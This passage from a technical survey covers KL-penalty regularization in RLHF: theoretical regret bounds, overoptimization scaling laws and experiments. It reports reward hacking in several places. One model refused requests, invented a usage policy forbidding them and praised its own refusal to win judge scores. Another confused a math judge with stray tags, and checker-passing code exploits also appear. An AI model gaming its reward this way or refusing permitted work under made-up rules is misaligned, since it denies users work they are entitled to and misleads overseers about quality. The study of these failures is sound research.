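Huang and colleagues use a problem with one prompt and four responses to illustrate the difference between the penalties. With $n=1{,}000$ comparisons, the reference policy writes a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses 0.05% of the time, and a worthless response the rest of the time. The safe response is worth 0.5, one rare response is worth 1, and the other is worth 0. The learner has to work out which rare response is the good one.

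There is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the comparisons. In that case, both possible reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The wrong function's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is only 0.03. The table shows the true reward of the resulting policies. The reference policy earns 0.25, and always writing the safe response earns 0.5.

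| $\beta$ | KL penalty | Chi-squared and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.145 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

At $\beta=0.05$, the KL-penalized policy produces the overrated response 96% of the time and does far worse than the policy it started from. With the combined penalty, the policy produces that response 0.5% of the time. The KL penalty does well at $\beta=0.145$, slightly better than the combined penalty, so this example shows only that the KL penalty is much more sensitive to $\beta$. In a more elaborate construction, Huang and colleagues show that no value of $\beta$ works for DPO.

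In 2024, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and co-authors proved that a sufficiently low average error in the learned reward on the training distribution guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow a policy trained on the learned reward to have high regret. Similar problems remain when that training includes a regularization penalty. These worst-case results show that high regret is possible at a given average error, but they do not measure how often it occurs.

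### Fast rates for the penalized objective

Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 are more favourable to KL. They show that the number of records a learner with a KL penalty needs can grow as $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the allowed regret, instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a regret of 0.01, this factor is 100 instead of 10,000. But most of these theorems measure regret in the penalized objective, not in true reward.

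The penalized regret of a policy $\hat\pi$ is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$, where $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy under the penalty. When the reward estimates are nearly right, this divergence is roughly proportional to the square of their error. For example, take two actions with equal rewards, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$. If the estimated reward for one action is 0.02 too high, the learned policy takes that action 55% of the time and its penalized regret is 0.0005. Since reward errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, the regret shrinks as $1/n$.

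Coverage matters because the squared error has to be averaged over some policy's actions. Zhao and colleagues start from a bound of $1/\beta$ times the average squared error under a policy somewhere between the learned policy and the best one. That intermediate policy might favour actions whose rewards are overestimated and which the data hardly cover. Their algorithm solves this problem by adding pessimism to the KL penalty. Once no estimate is too high, the average squared error under $\pi_\beta$ is at least as large as under the intermediate policy, so it can replace that average in the bound. The data then need to cover only $\pi_\beta$. The result also assumes that the learner's class of reward functions contains the true one.

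Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out almost completely how the rate depends on $\beta$ for a table of $S$ contexts and $A$ actions. Their algorithm averages the rewards in each cell of the table, subtracts a margin that shrinks with the number of records in the cell, and applies the KL formula. If $C^*$ limits the largest importance weight of $\pi_\beta$, the penalized regret is, apart from constants and logarithms,

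$$\frac{SAC^*}{\beta n}\quad\text{for large }\beta,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}\quad\text{for small }\beta.$$

The rate changes at $\beta=\sqrt{SAC^*/n}$, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case on either side of that value. With 100 contexts, 10 actions, $C^*=2$ and 200,000 records, these expressions give 0.01 at $\beta=1$ and 0.1 at $\beta=0.1$ or below. The fast rate therefore depends on strong regularization. The theorem assumes that the reference policy collected the records and that each record contains a noisy observation of the true reward, not a comparison.

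*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) obtains a rate of $1/\varepsilon$ from comparisons without added pessimism. The KL penalty guarantees some coverage because it limits the best policy's importance weights to $\exp(1/\beta)$ for rewards between 0 and 1. But the amount of data needed also scales with this factor, and halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the factor from about 22,000 to 485 million. The result is therefore useful only when $\beta$ is large compared with the range of rewards.

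| Result | Regret measured in | Pessimism | Data needed for regret $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Penalized objective | Added to KL | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Ji and colleagues | Penalized objective | Added to KL | $1/\varepsilon$ for large $\beta$, $1/\varepsilon^2$ for small |
| *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* | Objective with the reversed KL | Added to KL | $1/\varepsilon$ |
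| Wu and colleagues | Penalized objective | None | $1/\varepsilon$, times a factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$ |
| Huang and colleagues | True reward | From the chi-squared penalty | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |

A small penalized regret doesn't imply a nearly optimal true reward. If the reference policy gives the best action in each context a probability of at least $p$, always taking that action has a KL divergence of at most $\log(1/p)$. Its penalized score can't exceed that of $\pi_\beta$, so

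$$V(\text{best action})-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\text{penalized regret}+\beta\log\frac1p.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the last term is 0.46, and more data do not reduce it. To guarantee a true reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best this way, we must shrink $\beta$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The data requirement, $C^*/(\beta\varepsilon)$, then grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so we lose the advantage of the fast rate.

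Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, obtains a fast rate in true reward, but only for the response that the learned reward ranks highest, not for the policy that fine-tuning produces. The expected regret of that response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, without pessimism, so reaching a regret of $\varepsilon$ requires a number of comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

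This assumes that, under every reward function the learner considers, the best response to each prompt beats all the others by at least some fixed amount, called the margin. Once the learner's estimation errors are smaller than the margin, it always picks the best response. For example, if two actions differ by 0.1 in average reward and the log contains 1,000 rewards between 0 and 1 for each, the chance of ranking them wrongly is below 0.005%. For language models, the margin is a strong assumption, since changing one word of the best response often gives another that is about as good. Kang suggests applying the condition to clearly distinct candidate responses.

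All the theorems with fast rates also assume that the learner can represent the reward that generated its data, and that this reward is the one it is supposed to maximize. If people consistently prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, their comparisons define a reward that favours confidence. More comparisons then bring the policy closer to the optimum for that reward, at the rate given by the theorem.

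## What have experiments with language models shown?

To measure how wrong a learned reward is, an experimenter needs to know the true reward of any response the trained model might write. Having people rate every response would be too expensive, so most studies use a large model in place of human judges and train a smaller reward model on its judgments.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they optimized a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell as the model moved away from its starting point.

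Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the change in gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted, and neither is the penalty coefficient. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The second curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

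The gold score falls because of errors in the proxy reward, since the responses that lose gold score are the ones the proxy rates highly. Some of this error comes from sampling error in the comparisons used to train the proxy. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and more data gave better gold scores. Policy size mattered less, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. But reinforcement learning reached a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit another.

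Gao and colleagues also varied the coefficient of the KL penalty. The penalty didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A larger coefficient only made the run settle closer to the initial policy, and stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence would have given the same gold score. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

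*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

### How far the data allow a model to go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy within $K$ nats of the reference, trained on $M$ comparisons, can then gain at most

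$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

in true reward. The limit from $K$ is the sub-Gaussian inequality of the previous section, applied to the true reward instead of the error. The limit from $M$ comes from counting. The comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the highest of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean on average.

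With $p=0.01$, 600 comparisons can support a KL divergence of about 2.6 nats, and 300,000 can support about 8.7. A larger divergence cannot raise the limit on true reward, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy. The PAC-Bayes weight on the KL divergence also falls as data accumulate, but here each tenfold increase in data supports only about 2.3 more nats.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and measured the highest gold score that each proxy could produce. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, while $M$ itself explained only 57%. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy support very slow growth without establishing a particular formula. The trend remained when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. They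 selected from or reweighted 8,192 stored responses per prompt instead of training policies, which limits the divergence to about 9 nats. The rule connects the two kinds of error because having too few comparisons is a sampling problem that gives the policy a wrong reward.

### Does the penalty help newer models?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, obtained much the same result as Gao and colleagues. They trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to imitate the scores of a gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the smaller judge with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The Llama model exploited the smaller judge in a similar way at every coefficient.

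Liu and colleagues at first seemed to have more success with judges that reason before giving a score. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge slightly less often on held-out responses than the 14-billion-parameter judge did (85.9 against 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), but models trained against it earned very high gold scores. When the researchers read one such model's responses, they found that it refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and praised its own refusal. These refusals also beat a Gemini model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. Gold scores can therefore be wrong too, and all the curves above measure agreement with a larger model, not with people.

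Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty clearly helped in some settings. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes with three kinds of reward: a reward model for general instructions, a small language model judging answers to school mathematics problems, and a program checking those answers. The first column of the table gives the percentage of wins against reference responses, and the other columns give accuracy on test problems.

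| | Reward model, 3B | Judge, 1.5B | Program, 1.5B | Program, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.3 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 3.0 |
| No penalty | 44.2 | 1.9 | 72.9 | 52.1 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 55.5 | 72.4 | 44.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2 | 67.8 | 75.7 | 56.2 |

The KL penalty helped with the two rewards that a model can easily exploit and made no difference or did harm with the program, as we would expect if its benefit comes from limiting reward error. The judge column exaggerates the benefit, because true accuracy without a penalty peaked early and then collapsed as the model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and tags. Early stopping would have preserved some of that accuracy. But in the first column, where all the methods used early stopping, the KL penalty still added 8.6 points, which goes against the finding of Gao and colleagues. This is one run with one model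 size, although the methods came in the same order with the smaller models.

### Penalties other than the action-level KL

The penalty in the last row of the table is the squared length of the gradient of the expected reward, not a distance from the starting model. It steers training away from parameters where a small change sharply changes the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such sharp peaks are often errors in the reward. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, so for language models the evidence for the penalty comes from the experiments.

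They also tried replacing the reference model with the current one at regular intervals during training. If training reached the optimum each time, each round would multiply the probabilities by another factor of $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, so $i$ rounds would give the same policy as one round with a coefficient of $\beta/i$. In practice, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on a summarization task from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed coefficient matched that. The result therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on the penalty, and none of the bounds on the final policy account for that path. Resets did not help a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them.

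Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared KL with the chi-squared divergence, which the theory favours. They also changed the penalty to compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, instead of comparing their actions in each state. They tested the penalties on traffic control, lockdown policy in a simulated pandemic, insulin dosing and RLHF, each with a flawed proxy reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

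| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

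Training without a penalty failed badly in every experiment, and every penalty prevented the worst failures. For insulin dosing, penalizing changes in the states a policy visits, rather than in its actions, mattered much more than replacing KL with chi-squared divergence. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range.

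A chatbot that writes one response per prompt has no later states for its actions to affect, so penalizing visits and penalizing actions are equivalent. In this setting, the gain from chi-squared was 0.13, less than the spread between runs under the KL penalty (0.27). Runs under chi-squared agreed more closely with each other, and chi-squared generally worked over a wider range of coefficients. The table reports the coefficient with the highest true reward for each penalty. A developer who can't observe the true reward couldn't pick that coefficient, so tolerance of a badly chosen one may be the more useful property. These results all concern reward error, since the simulators and models can supply as many samples as the experimenter wants.

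### Learning from logged text

The experiments so far sample new responses and score them with a learned reward. The closest match to the bandit theory is a translation service that logs its translations along with users' feedback. Carolin Lawrence, Artem Sokolov and Stefan Riezler studied this case in 2017. A commercial service normally shows the translation it considers most probable, so the propensity is 1 for that translation and 0 for all others. Importance weighting then can't give an unbiased estimate for a new policy, and the IPS objective reduces to

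$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\pi(a_i\mid x_i).$$

If rewards are never negative, a learner can maximize this objective by giving every logged translation a probability of 1, including the bad ones. For example, if the log holds translations of two different sentences, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, the objective is highest when both have probability 1. Dividing by the sum of the probabilities instead of by $n$ fixes this, because the learner can now improve the objective by making the bad translation less likely. But the learner may then avoid every logged translation except the best one. Lawrence and co-authors countered this by adding a reward predictor as a control variate. In simulations that used reference translations to generate the feedback, their methods improved on the logging system by up to 2 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation.

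This work addresses sampling error and poor coverage, because the simulated feedback was the true objective. The log contains no evidence about translations that the service never showed, so the improvement must come from generalization. For instance, a phrase that earned good feedback in one sentence can be useful in another.

Feedback from real users adds error to the reward even when no reward model is used. In 2018, Julia Kreutzer and co-authors studied logs from the shopping site eBay and found that users' star ratings of translations were too unreliable to learn from, but that feedback inferred from how people searched improved the translation system. Eric Han and co-authors at Meta used the direct method, training a reward model on logged reactions to a chatbot's responses and then optimizing the chatbot against it. They reported in 2025 that this raised the rate of "love" reactions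 by 28% in a live test but also led to reward hacking.

Reweighting the log is impractical for long responses because the ratios for hundreds of tokens multiply into extreme importance weights. Common training methods therefore use a separate ratio for each token and clip it. Liu and colleagues train their judges with GRPO, which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt, and clip the ratios at 0.8 and 1.3. A token's ratio leaves out how much more or less likely the new model was to write the preceding tokens. This omission causes a small error when the old model is a few updates behind, but it could cause a large one for a log collected a year ago.

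Aouali recommends a weighted log-likelihood for large sets of actions. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so this objective avoids the product of ratios and can be used on text.

### Training with automatic checkers

Developers often weaken or drop the KL penalty when a program can check the answers. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models removed it to let the model move further from its starting point, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two more projects from 2025 that trained reasoning models without the penalty. One found that performance kept improving, and the other argued that there is no need to suppress a large divergence if it supports better reasoning. The penalty remains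 standard with learned rewards, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026.

The argument for dropping the KL penalty is that when the checker is reliable, there is little reward error to guard against, but the penalty still limits what the model can learn. In the first table, the penalty lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 8 points.

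Checkers can also be wrong, for example when a program accepts code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The KL penalty does little about this, because the policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. If the starting model solves a problem 8% of the time and exploits the checker 2% of the time, a fifth of its accepted responses are exploits, and the optimal policy has the same share at any coefficient. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports an experiment in which training without a heavy penalty had reduced that share. Raising the coefficient to 0.3 removed the reduction and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty helps against exploits only if they make up a smaller share of accepted responses in the starting model than they would after training without the penalty.

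### Forgetting

Staying near the starting model may also help a model keep its earlier abilities. In 2025, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the base model, measured on prompts from the new task. This benefit is unrelated to sampling error or reward error, and the PAC-Bayesian bounds don't cover it because they only concern reward on the kind of prompts that the data contain.

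The reinforcement-learning runs stayed close to the starting model without an explicit KL penalty. A model that learns from its own responses tends to move towards solutions to which it already assigns fairly high probability, whereas supervised examples can move it towards solutions regardless of their probability. An explicit penalty may not be enough to preserve a model's abilities. In 2022, Long Ouyang and co-authors at OpenAI found that training InstructGPT made the model worse at some standard language tasks. Raising the KL coefficient to a hundred times its default did not fully restore performance, and mixing the original training text into the updates worked better.

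One possible reason is the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, averages over the new model's responses, so responses the model has stopped giving barely affect it. Suppose the reference answers in two styles equally often, and training reduces the second to one response in a million. The usual divergence is only 0.69 nats, but the reversed one, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, is 6.2 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both while raising the penalty coefficient as high as 1.0 in a model that had begun to overoptimize. The usual divergence shrank drastically, while the reversed one shrank much more slowly.

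### Biased estimates of the KL penalty

The comparisons above assume that a "KL penalty" in the code penalizes the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues cite two analyses from 2025 that found biased gradients in several common implementations. The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. Changing the model also changes which responses it writes, and a program that differentiates $\ell$ with the response held fixed leaves this out. It computes only $\nabla\log\pi$, whose average is always zero, so the penalty adds noise to training but on average doesn't push the model in any direction.

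GRPO as first published uses $e^{-\ell}-1+\ell$, which has the same average and is never negative. The three gradients for one response are

$$\underbrace{\ell\,\nabla\log\pi}_{\text{correct}},\qquad\underbrace{\nabla\log\pi}_{\text{from }\ell},\qquad\underbrace{(1-e^{-\ell})\,\nabla\log\pi}_{\text{from }e^{-\ell}-1+\ell}.$$

On average, the third is the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. If training raises a response's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5, the factor in the correct gradient is 8.5, while the factor in the third cannot exceed 1. The difference is greatest for responses that have become much more common than under the reference, and these are the responses a reward model is most likely to misjudge.

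This bias makes training optimize a different objective from the stated one, and neither more data nor a better reward model would correct it. Two experiments with the same coefficient may have applied quite different penalties, which could explain some of the disagreement about whether the penalty helps.
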